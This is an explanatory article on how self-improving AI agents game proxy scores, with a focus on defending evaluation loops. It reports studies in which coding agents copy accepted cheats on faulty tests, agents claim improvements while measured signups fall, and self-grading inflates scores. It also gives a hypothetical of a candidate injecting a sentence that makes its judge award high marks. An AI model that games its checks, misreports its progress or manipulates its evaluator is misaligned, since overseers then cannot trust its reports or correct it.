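# Guarding self-improving AI systems against proxy-metric gaming with independent outcome measures

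## What a self-improving loop is and what its scores stand for

A self-improving AI system helps to produce its own next version. Most current examples are agents, in which a large language model repeatedly reads its situation, chooses an action and reads the result until it finishes a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model's numerical weights plus a scaffold around them. The scaffold holds the prompt (written instructions), a memory, a set of tools, and control logic such as routing rules and safety limits. In the paper's notation, the next version is Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁…ₜ, Eₜ), where Eₜ is the signal from running the agent on some tasks and U is the rule that turns this signal into a lasting change to the weights or scaffold. An agent that learns something during a conversation and loses it at the end has adapted, but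 it has not improved itself in this sense.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes in its definition that a version counts as better when some evaluator rates it as better. The evaluator may be a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another language model. Trouble arises because its ratings may not correlate with the result that people wanted.

### One turn of the loop

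Each turn of the loop has four steps. First, the system proposes a change to itself, which yields a candidate. Something then scores the candidate. Next, a rule called the acceptance gate determines whether the candidate replaces the incumbent, which is the accepted version now in use. Finally, the system stores what it has accepted, and the next turn starts from there.

The running example is an invented customer-support agent that answers an online shop's customers by chat. It can edit its own prompt, memory and skills (stored routines, such as tracing a parcel and reordering the contents if the carrier lost it). Each night it reads the day's transcripts and drafts one change, such as a new line in the prompt about offering a replacement before asking for photographs. The operator runs this candidate version on a few hundred conversations, and a second language model, the judge, scores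 each transcript out of ten. If the candidate's average score beats the current version's, the change stays.

When a system edits itself, changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, as Ren and colleagues note. An operator can delete a bad line from a prompt, while further training of the weights takes a lot of computing and alters behaviour broadly. Skills are harder to classify, because a skill may be stored in a tool, an instruction, a memory entry or the weights. Ren and colleagues therefore define a skill by what it does, as a named update that the agent keeps and reuses.

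### Three systems that run such a loop

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an early skill-library loop for the game Minecraft. GPT-4's weights stay frozen, and only its library of programs grows. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the player's current state and writes a program to carry it out. The game runs the program and returns messages (for instance, that the player is two planks short) along with any programming errors, and GPT-4 rewrites the code. A second instance of GPT-4 then judges from the player's state whether the program achieved the task. If it judges that the program succeeded, the system adds the program to the library with a description of what it does, and can retrieve it and build on it in later tasks. After four failed rounds, the system moves on to another task.

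Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. When Wang and colleagues removed the second instance's check, the number of items fell by 73%, so much of Voyager's performance depended on the accept-or-reject step. The comparison is informative because it counts items the player really obtained in the game, whatever the check concluded. The check sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as a sign that the player had beaten a spider. Wrongly rejecting a program in this way loses a useful skill. The check could also wrongly accept a broken program, which would then enter the library, where later programs might call it.

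In a second kind of loop, the system edits its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent that had two tools, a command line and a file editor. On each turn, an agent from the archive of earlier versions examines the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature, and adds it to its code. The new agent first tries 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest agents face 200 in all. After 80 turns, the share of solved tasks had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in Python, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The agents' changes to their code included a more precise file editor and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has another model choose the best.

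In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improving routine editable as well. In the earlier system, a fixed, handwritten procedure determined where the agent should improve. A hyperagent combines the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program that can rewrite both. It cannot change the evaluator, the task data or the underlying model, and in the main experiments it also cannot change the rule for choosing parents. One reason *Hyperagents* gives for these limits is to prevent gaming of the evaluation.

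Neither of these two systems has a strict acceptance gate. A new agent enters the archive if it runs and, in the Darwin Gödel Machine, can still edit code, whatever its score. The score acts later, through the choice of parents. In *Hyperagents* each archived agent gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is its score between 0 and 1, m the average score of the three best agents, and n the number of working children it already has. With equal n, an agent 0.1 above m gets a weight of 0.73 and an agent 0.1 below it 0.27, so a gap of twenty percentage points makes the first about 2.7 times as likely to be a parent. The looseness has a purpose. On SWE-bench the line that led to the best agent passed through two versions that scored worse than their parents, and a strict gate would have thrown both away. But an agent with an inflated score has more descendants too.

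### Proxy, ground truth and outcome

The judge's mark in the support example is a proxy, a cheap and fast score that stands in for the result that matters. The ground truth is that result, measured as directly as possible. For the support agent, it is a problem resolved with no hand-off to a human and no renewed contact within seven days. The judge gives its mark in seconds, whereas measuring the ground truth takes a week. It also requires some check that the problem was resolved, because customers who have given up don't make contact again either.

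An outcome measure records the results of a system's work rather than the system's own account of it. If an agent writes that it has issued a refund, the transcript contains a claim, and the payment records show whether the refund was made. A judge that reads only transcripts is scoring claims, so a self-improving agent can raise its score by making more convincing claims without producing better results.

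The coding systems rely on a similar substitution, which their builders acknowledge. A key assumption of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that an agent with a higher benchmark score is better at coding, and therefore better at modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues offer some support for this. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, while the starting agent solved 14.2%. Evolving on Polyglot produced a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. These results are decent evidence that the system learned more than the quirks of one test, but weaker evidence about qualities that no coding benchmark measures. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks miss properties such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify the misalignment over successive generations.

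In *Hyperagents*, the score for predicting whether a conference accepted a paper rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on withheld test cases. The initial score was zero because the answers were in the wrong format, so it was little evidence of the model's ability to review papers, and part of the improvement came from learning the format. Zhang and colleagues point this out, and also concede that hiding the test tasks "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy". The paper reprints the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosing prompt, which includes SWE-bench's private tests along with the results. The step that plans the agent's next version can therefore see tests that are hidden from the agent while it solves a task.

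### When raising the proxy can lower the true result

The general worry is known in economics as Goodhart's law: once people use a metric as a target, it stops being a good metric. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and co-authors, illustrates it with a cleaning robot. In ordinary use, an office gets cleaner in proportion to the bleach the robot uses. But if designers reward the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

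Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the worry into a definition. Let a policy π be a rule for choosing actions, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward it can expect under the proxy and under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if no switch from one policy to another can raise the proxy's expected value while lowering the expected true reward. Suppose the current support agent averages 7.8 on the judge's score and resolves 64 of every 100 problems. A candidate that ends every chat with a warm assurance that everything is now fine averages 8.3 and resolves 61. These two versions are enough to make the judge's score hackable.

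Their example is a robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse job above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The things a proxy leaves out must together be worth no more than any single thing it keeps. Coarse rounding can also make a proxy hackable. Counting each room as 1 is safe when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It fails if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together. An operator can check these conditions for three rooms but would struggle to check them for a support desk.

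The main theorem states that, over all policies that may choose their actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and with two different sets of weights, some small shift in behaviour nearly always raises one sum and lowers the other. For any finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards do exist. This result is of little practical help to a loop's operator, even though a loop only tries finitely many candidates, because the operator has to pick the proxy before the system has invented them.

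The theorem is also limited in the other direction, because it proves that a harmful pair of policies exists but not whether a given search will find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls the definition too restrictive and says it needs a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This is close to the comparison an operator faces, with the incumbent as the reference. But if a candidate raises the judge's score and leaves resolutions unchanged, this definition doesn't count it as hacking, even though the operator has gained nothing and now believes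 otherwise. In the broad sense that suits self-improving loops, proxy gaming means raising the proxy without raising the ground truth, intentionally or not.

### Current practice and two ideas from 2016

Self-improving systems depended on outside evaluators as early as the 1980s. EURISKO, a program from that decade that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, owed much of its practical success to a user who removed unproductive rules by hand, according to Ren and colleagues. Today this selection is usually automatic. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026, and distinguished three kinds of loop: those in which a person reviews each change, those in which an automatic signal selects changes while a person checks outcomes and controls deployment, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe loops of the second kind that improve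 a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Loops that also rewrite their evaluator are rare.

The survey ranks evaluators from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom, and observes that demonstrated improvement is stronger with higher-ranked evaluators. Its proportions are rough because one annotator classified the papers, largely by keyword rules, and it covers the leading laboratories' practice only where they have published it. The ranking still helps place the support agent. The agent's judge is a language model with no guarantee of correctness, so it ranks well below a proof checker. If the judge is a copy of the agent's own model, the agent is in effect grading itself, which tends to fail.

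*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes two ideas for protecting such a loop. The first, "multiple rewards", for which it cites earlier work, is to combine several proxies for the same informal goal, for example by taking their average or minimum. The paper suggests that a combination may be harder to hack, though some bad behaviour may still affect all the proxies in a correlated way. The second, "trip wires", is to plant weaknesses that an agent could exploit but should not, monitor them, and stop the agent as soon as it exploits one. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable agent might see through the trap and avoid it.

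For a self-improving loop, the more useful tripwire is a monitor with a preset alarm threshold that stops or reverts the loop when the proxy no longer tracks the ground truth. The support agent's operator could decide beforehand to halt all edits if the judge's average rises over a month while the seven-day resolution rate falls by three points. This alarm requires no bait or theory of what the agent is doing, but it does need a steady supply of ground truth. For that, the 2016 paper's discussion of oversight suggests combining a few calls to the true objective with frequent calls to an imperfect proxy, and learning under which conditions the proxy is valid.

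## Why loops that grade their own changes degrade

Ground truth for the support agent takes a week to arrive, so an operator may be tempted to let the agent grade its own changes. The agent may do the scoring itself, a copy of it may do so, or the score may come from tests that the agent wrote or can edit. Such a loop can degrade even without deceit. If the agent makes a mistake when it drafts a change and the grader makes the same mistake when it scores the change, the loop can accept the change, which then becomes part of the system that drafts the next one.

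### Mistakes that the proposer and the grader share

Suppose the model behind the support agent treats warm, thorough replies as good ones, and it drafts a prompt line that calls for longer apologies. The judge runs on the same model, so it scores the longer apologies higher and the change is approved. A customer with a missing parcel now gets a longer apology but still no parcel. When the grader is a copy of the agent's model, it is most likely to approve the same harmful changes that the agent is most likely to propose. A grader built differently would also make mistakes, but it would not be especially likely to make this one.

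Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, produced this effect with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One instance of a language model judged each essay, giving written feedback and marks from 1 to 10, and a second instance of the same model rewrote it. Each essay went through five rewrites. 23 human annotators with a background in the humanities also marked the essays against the same rubric, with three people to each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's marks climbed well above the human marks, which fell towards the end. Both sets of marks kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the human marks for depth, detail and style levelled off after one rewrite or fell.

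Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge are prone to the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but their controls suggest that the shared conversation mattered at least as much. When another instance of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human scores. When the author and the judge saw different numbers of past rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. The gap was larger when both saw the last three rounds than when both saw only one.

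The experiment never paired two different models, so it can't show how much a different grader would have helped. With GPT-4, the judge's marks were still too high, but the human marks also rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, and the loop improved an essay rather than the agent itself, so the study is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in current systems. It does suggest a simple precaution for the support desk: starting the judge afresh each night and withholding the agent's reasons for the change.

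### A preference for familiar text

A model may also favour its own style of output, a bias known as self-preference. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reviews the evidence. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that language-model judges favour answers like their own, and Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that the better a model recognises its own text, the more strongly it prefers that text. Pan and colleagues call Zheng's evidence limited. They also cite work by Li and co-authors, in which models ranked machine-written answers above human-written ones more often than human evaluators did.

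These experiments compare finished answers. In a loop, however, the incumbent and the candidate both come from the same model, so a constant bonus for familiar text would cancel out when the gate compares them. The bonus does harm if the candidate has more of the favoured style than the incumbent. Selecting on the judge's score will tend to favour such candidates, because adding a little more of the style is an easy way to raise it. A self-preference that looks small in a single comparison could therefore push a loop steadily towards that style, though none of these studies measured this.

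### Tests that become easier

An agent that maintains its own tests can change the tests as well as the work they measure. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, point out that a higher pass rate may then reflect a real improvement, an easier sample of cases, a narrower metric, or tests that share the new version's mistaken assumption. This can happen even if the agent isn't cheating. For example, the support agent might rewrite its refund routine and then fail four partial-refund conversations in its set of 50 test conversations. It could conclude that those four describe an outdated policy, replace them with simple full-refund conversations, and pass all 50.

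Someone reading the log would see sensible tidying of old tests, but over many nights the test file would come to hold the cases that the agent already handles. A rule that tests may only become stricter gives little protection, because an agent can add demanding tests for easy situations. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with Atari games, all 35 programs that agents wrote and tested themselves finished with self-scores of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of them played worse than random.

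### The most a gate can learn from the agent's evidence

All of these mechanisms weaken the link between what the gate sees and whether a change is good. Guo and colleagues express the consequence as a limit on any gate that relies on such evidence. Let O be everything the gate can see about a candidate, such as the agent's summary and its test results. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of O for candidates that leave the system no worse, and P₋ the distribution for candidates that make it worse. A gate is a rule that rejects some values of O and accepts the rest. If R is the set of values it rejects, its two error rates are

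α = P₊(R), the share of good changes it rejects, and

β = 1 − P₋(R), the share of bad changes it accepts.

Adding them gives

α + β = 1 − [P₋(R) − P₊(R)].

The bracket is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to one event, namely that O falls in R. The total variation distance between two distributions, written TV, is the largest such difference over all possible events. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The bracket can't exceed it, so

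α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

A gate that decides partly by chance does no better, because its error rates are averages over gates of this kind.

If the distance is 0.2, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them must be 0.4 or more. Suppose the gate for the support agent sees only whether the agent calls the change a clear improvement in its report. The agent writes this about 90% of its good changes and 70% of its bad ones, which makes the distance 0.2. A gate that accepts a change whenever the phrase appears rejects 10% of the good changes and accepts 70% of the bad ones. These error rates add up to 0.8, so no other rule based on the same information has a lower sum. Accepting every change or tossing a coin gives a sum of 1. If 40 of 100 drafted changes are good and 60 are bad, this gate accepts 36 good ones and 42 bad ones, so more than half of the changes it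 accepts make the agent worse.

A more capable judge may get closer to the limit than a weak one, but it can't pass the limit by reading the same evidence more carefully, and five judges who read the same report can't either. Evidence from outside the loop can raise the limit, but only if it differs between good and bad changes, so a second opinion from somebody who knows nothing about parcels doesn't help.

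Guo and colleagues stress that the bound is conditional. It doesn't show that an agent's own evidence is always uninformative. If a program won't run, for example, its log separates good code from bad very well for that fault. An operator can learn how large the distance is only by finding out whether each change in a sample was actually good. A gate may do much worse than the best the bound allows, and the result covers a single decision, so it doesn't show how fast errors accumulate over a hundred.

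### A loop that recorded progress while signups fell

Park and Choi wanted to measure how a gate's access to evidence affects a loop. Their interest came from a web service whose autonomous agent judged its own work for six weeks. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and other outside figures stayed at zero or flat. A single case can't establish a cause, so they built a controlled version. Their paper is a preliminary draft reporting a small pilot.

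In the pilot, an agent edited a web page and the steps of its signup process in order to get more signups. A simulator, which the agent could not reach, calculated the number of signups from four features of the page: whether it had a clear button, how heavy it was to load, how many steps a visitor had to complete and how long the text was. Within each run the simulated visitors stayed the same, so chance could not turn an improvement into a decline. The agent's model and tools were the same throughout, and only the gate varied:

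- The self-report gate accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why the edit was an improvement.
- The judge gate used a stronger model, which read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. Its prompt demanded evidence, told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can hurt signups.
- The measured gate accepted a change only if the simulator's count rose.

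Each gate governed three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but the simulator recorded no gain or a loss in 56% of them. The self-report gate therefore accepted every change.

One of its runs began well and then declined. Removing two steps from the signup process raised the count from 33 to 47, a better headline and a clear button raised it to 95, and dropping a verification step raised it to 104. The agent then added a line about other satisfied users, an email field and a named testimonial. These changes lowered the count by 6, 1 and 6, and the run ended at 91 with six recorded improvements. Across its three runs, this gate averaged a peak of 95.0 signups and a final count of 76.7. The agent's opinion agreed with the count at first because the early changes were so clearly useful, but it became a poor guide once those easy gains were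 gone.

The strong judge did only slightly better. It accepted 40% of the changes that brought no gain and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. Of the nine changes it accepted, four (44%) were regressions. It approved a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but signups fell by 23. Its runs peaked at 100.0 signups on average and ended at 86.7, compared with 113.0 under the measured gate. In three more runs, Park and Choi told the agent only whether the measured gate had accepted its change. These runs ended at 110.0, which suggests that most of the benefit came from blocking bad changes rather than giving the agent better information.

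The judge's two error rates add up to 0.775. By the bound above, the evidence it read must have separated good changes from bad by a distance of at least 0.225, if we take rates from 18 cycles at face value. The true distance may have been far larger. The simulator's count depended only on the files, which the judge had in full, so a reader who knew the simulator's weights could have predicted every result. The judge did not know how visitors respond to a heavier page or a longer text. Park and Choi conclude that open-ended goals of this kind structurally require an evaluator with access to real outcomes. Their pilot supports a slightly weaker claim, that critical reading did not replace measurement here. They did not test a judge that had seen the measured results of earlier changes and might have learned the weights from them.

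The experimenters also ran a task on which they expected the judge to succeed. The page now had to meet five written requirements, such as having an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text, and every gate had the list. The same judge accepted no unproductive changes. Half of the changes the self-report gate accepted were still unproductive, because that gate never checked the page against the list. Wrongly accepted changes were milder on this task, typically needless edits that did no damage. Even so, the judge's success here makes it unlikely that it was simply incompetent.

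Several features of the pilot limit what it can show. The measured gate's perfect record follows from its definition. The 44% depends on weights that Park and Choi chose for their simulator, and with other weights the same decorative changes might have helped. The simulator also counts every signup as a success, so the experiment recorded an error when the judge rejected removing a verification step because it would bring in unverified accounts. A real business might well have agreed with the judge. Park and Choi's draft plan counted only changes with an effect of exactly zero as false progress. They later included harmful changes, a sensible revision that they disclose, but under the original wording all three gates would have had a false-progress rate of zero.

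### Training on a model's own majority vote

A single model can be used as if it were several independent graders, by asking it many times and taking the most common answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this works if each answer is independently right with a probability p above one half, because the chance that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time with 5 answers and 85% of the time with 25.

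But p differs from question to question. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 40% of the time, the majority of 25 answers is right 15% of the time. Repeated sampling removes random variation between answers but doesn't correct the model's systematic mistakes.

A self-improving loop can use majority voting as its training reward, giving the model a point for each answer that matches its own majority answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The model becomes reliably right on questions it already mostly answered correctly, but training also removes the occasional correct answers that might have revealed its mistakes on questions it mostly got wrong.

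*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), by Shafayat and co-authors, reports that such training improved performance up to a peak. Later the reward that the model assigned to itself suddenly jumped, and its accuracy on held-out tests collapsed at about the same time. The same thing happened when they trained on a set of mathematics problems for more than two complete passes. Training on a set of unlabelled test questions did improve the model's majority-vote answers to those questions. An operator who watched only the reward would have had trouble telling the useful part of the training from the collapse, because the reward rose in both.

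*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a collapsed model. After 846 training steps on science questions, a small model from the Qwen family gave the final answer 0 both to a problem about dissolving sucrose and to one about a turning wheel. Its reasoning still contained the correct results, 68.4 grams for the first and a formula for the maximum speed for the second. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0. The model had converged on one answer to very different questions, rather than just on its most common answer to each.

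Researchers have since developed safeguards. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. According to the survey, such safeguards reduce the bias, but the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

### Accepted errors become examples

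Accepting one wrong answer can lead to more, because many agents store their past work and retrieve the most similar cases when a new task arrives. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the closer a stored task was to the new one, the more closely the agent's new output resembled the stored output. This is useful if the stored work was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error and may then store the repetition as another example.

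Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. The first answered questions about hospital records by writing code, the second planned routes for a car, and the third identified attacks on a network of connected devices. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples. The researchers compared four rules for adding new ones: add nothing, add everything, add what a language model approves, or add what matches the known correct result. The last rule stands in for a careful human checker.

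| Rule for adding to memory | Hospital records (% correct) | Driving (% successful) | Network attacks (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Add what matches the correct result | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Adding everything to memory worked worse than keeping the memory fixed, though the difference was negligible on network attacks. Adding only what the language model approved helped greatly with hospital records, but on driving it left the agent worse off than one with a fixed memory. An imperfect grader can therefore help on one task and do harm on another, and the operator can't tell which from the grader's own verdicts.

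Xiong and colleagues also traced how errors spread in the driving agent. They ran a second version that retrieved the same past situations but was given the correct route instead of the one the agent had taken. The agents that stored everything, or everything the language model approved, fell further and further behind the corrected version. The agent with strict selection closed the gap and moved slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

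Cleaning the memory later also requires accurate grading. When the strict check identified poor results, deleting the examples that had led to them raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.33% to 67.67%. When the language model identified them, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%, because the model's mistakes now removed good examples as well as admitting bad ones.

Agents also store general rules that they infer from past cases. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a faulty rule may return after someone deletes it. Suppose the support agent records that customers with late parcels want a voucher, and offers vouchers for a month before an engineer deletes the rule. That month's transcripts remain in memory, and the next time the system looks for lessons in them, it may infer the same rule again.

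The paper tested whether keeping such rules helps by comparing agents that used a newly written rule for one task and then discarded it with agents that stored it for reuse. Discarding did better in all four comparisons. With Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, success on simulated household tasks was 54.7% when the agent discarded its rules and 26.7% when it kept them. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%. These comparisons show that stored rules did harm in those settings, but they don't show that the agents inferred errors again after those errors were deleted. The paper acknowledges that its only evidence for that is statistical associations between older and newer rules.

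Memory can pass on shortcuts as well as honest errors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School study, gave coding agents problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating, for example by returning the wrong value it expected. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' previous submissions, in which an automatic check had labelled submissions as accepted if they passed the visible tests.

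Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. These agents were reading what their live colleagues had submitted, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Vaid therefore also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. With gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 44% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 96% when it held one. One accepted cheat also raised the rate from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra.

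A self-improving agent usually reads its own past work rather than a colleague's. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a colleague's. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that this ranking may depend on the setting, since another team found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did.

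Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But in one experiment a language-model reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both hold: agents treat the word "accepted" as permission, and the record shows them a method that passes when every honest attempt fails. If the second is right, agents may still learn a cheat from the log after a gate has rejected it. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work from the record stops the copying.

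It is less clear how far such a habit carries over to new tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Short notes seem to pass on much less of the habit than a full transcript does. The experiments used fixed model weights, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they are better evidence of how a shortcut spreads than of how often one arises in practice.

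### When self-grading is good enough

Self-grading works best when the result that matters is visible in the work itself and the grader checks it, such as whether a program compiles or a page contains an email field. Park and Choi accept that a separate evaluator is unnecessary overhead for tasks like these. They also cite *EvilGenie*, a 2025 benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, on which a language-model judge was highly effective at spotting reward hacking in code and hidden tests added little. However, the criteria must stay fixed, because a visible result guarantees little if the agent can rewrite the requirements or the tests.

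Degradation also depends on how long the loop runs and what it keeps. If an agent revises a draft twice and then discards its notes, an error has little chance to spread. In the essay study, most of the gain that people could see came early. Majority voting is reasonable for questions the model usually gets right, with a held-out test to show when further training stops helping. Early in a project, when obvious improvements remain, even a poor grader may accept mostly good changes.

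The support agent could safely grade some of its own work, such as whether a reply quotes the right order number, stays within the refund limit and is in the customer's language, as long as the operator writes those checks and the agent can't edit them. To find out whether the customer's problem was solved, the operator still has to look at which customers got in touch again within seven days and confirm the outcome with some of those who didn't.

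## Why a fixed external score fails under repeated selection

Suppose the operator of the support agent stops it from grading itself and instead has every candidate scored by a judge built on another company's model. The agent can't edit the judge or its instructions. This judge should share fewer of the agent's mistakes, but it still makes its own. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will tend to keep the ones the judge overrates, even without any tampering.

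### Choosing the best of 100 candidates

We can estimate the size of this effect with a short calculation. Each candidate's score is S = X + Z, where X is its true gain over the incumbent and Z is the judge's error. We assume that X and Z are independent and that each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The operator scores 100 candidates and picks the highest-scoring one.

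The variances of X and Z add up to 2, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 2.508 × 1.414 = 3.55. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a rule for how much of such a score is real. For independent normal variables, a candidate with score s has an expected true gain of

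E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[S]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Both means are 0 here and the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected true gain is about 1.77. The other 1.77 points of its expected score are error. The judge's errors average zero over all 100 candidates, but the winner's error is positive on average because picking the highest score favors candidates that the judge scored too high.

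The winner is still a good choice, since a candidate picked at random would bring no gain on average. The damage is greater when most drafts make the agent worse, as may well happen once the agent works reasonably well. If the average draft has a true gain of −1.5 and the standard deviations stay at 1, the rule gives an expected true gain of s/2 − 0.75. A candidate then needs a score above 1.5 before the operator should expect any improvement. A gate that accepts every positive score would let in many harmful changes.

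Error also makes up a larger share of the winning score as the easy improvements run out. Suppose the drafts' true gains again average zero but now have a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the judge's errors vary as much as before. The best-scoring of 100 drafts still has an expected score of 2.52, but its expected true gain is 0.025. An operator watching the scores would see progress continue at about 70% of its former rate, although real progress had almost stopped.

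Scoring the winner again on fresh conversations would remove the part of the error that came from an easy sample of customers, but the judge's bias toward long apologies would still raise the score.

### When a few errors are very large

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose that one candidate in 100 also triggers a flaw in the judge, for example by ending its chats with a sentence that the judge treats as an instruction to give high marks. The flaw adds between 20 and 1,000 points to the candidate's score, regardless of its true gain. The table compares the winner's expected true gain with and without this flaw.

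| Candidates scored | True gain, normal errors only | True gain, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 2.15 | 0.01 |

With 10 candidates, probably none triggers the flaw, and the score works almost as well as before. With 500, the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. The winner is then nearly always the candidate with the largest bonus, and its true gain is that of a randomly drawn candidate. Searching more candidates therefore makes the result worse, even though the judge has not changed.

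The example imitates what mathematicians call a heavy tail, in which the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution has a light tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens to the true gain when selection demands an ever higher score. They first summarise earlier results for errors that are independent of the gain:

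- If both have light tails, the expected true gain keeps rising, although among the selected candidates the correlation between score and gain fades to zero.
- If only the error has a heavy tail, the expected true gain stays below some ceiling, however strict the selection.
- If only the true gain has a heavy tail, selection does no harm.
- If both tails are heavy, the result depends on which is heavier.

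Majka and El-Mhamdi then drop the assumption of independence. For normal variables, the first result still holds, and the expected gain grows in proportion to the score by a factor of (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the gain, b is the variance of the error and c is the covariance of the two. Their proof assumes that a is larger than b, so it doesn't cover the case of equal variances above, which has to rely on the rule from Gao and co-authors.

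Their heavy-tailed example is more troubling because strict selection does worse than picking at random. The true gain follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the largest errors tend to come with the smallest gains. As the required score rises, the expected gain falls towards 0, the lowest value it can take. They constructed this example to show that the effect is possible, and call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. Something similar could happen at the support desk if the agent wrote its most soothing messages in the chats where it had failed to trace the parcel.

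Scoring out of ten limits the size of a judge's errors but offers little protection, because a candidate that uses a trick to get full marks still beats any that averages 8.3 honestly.

### How the true result rises and then falls

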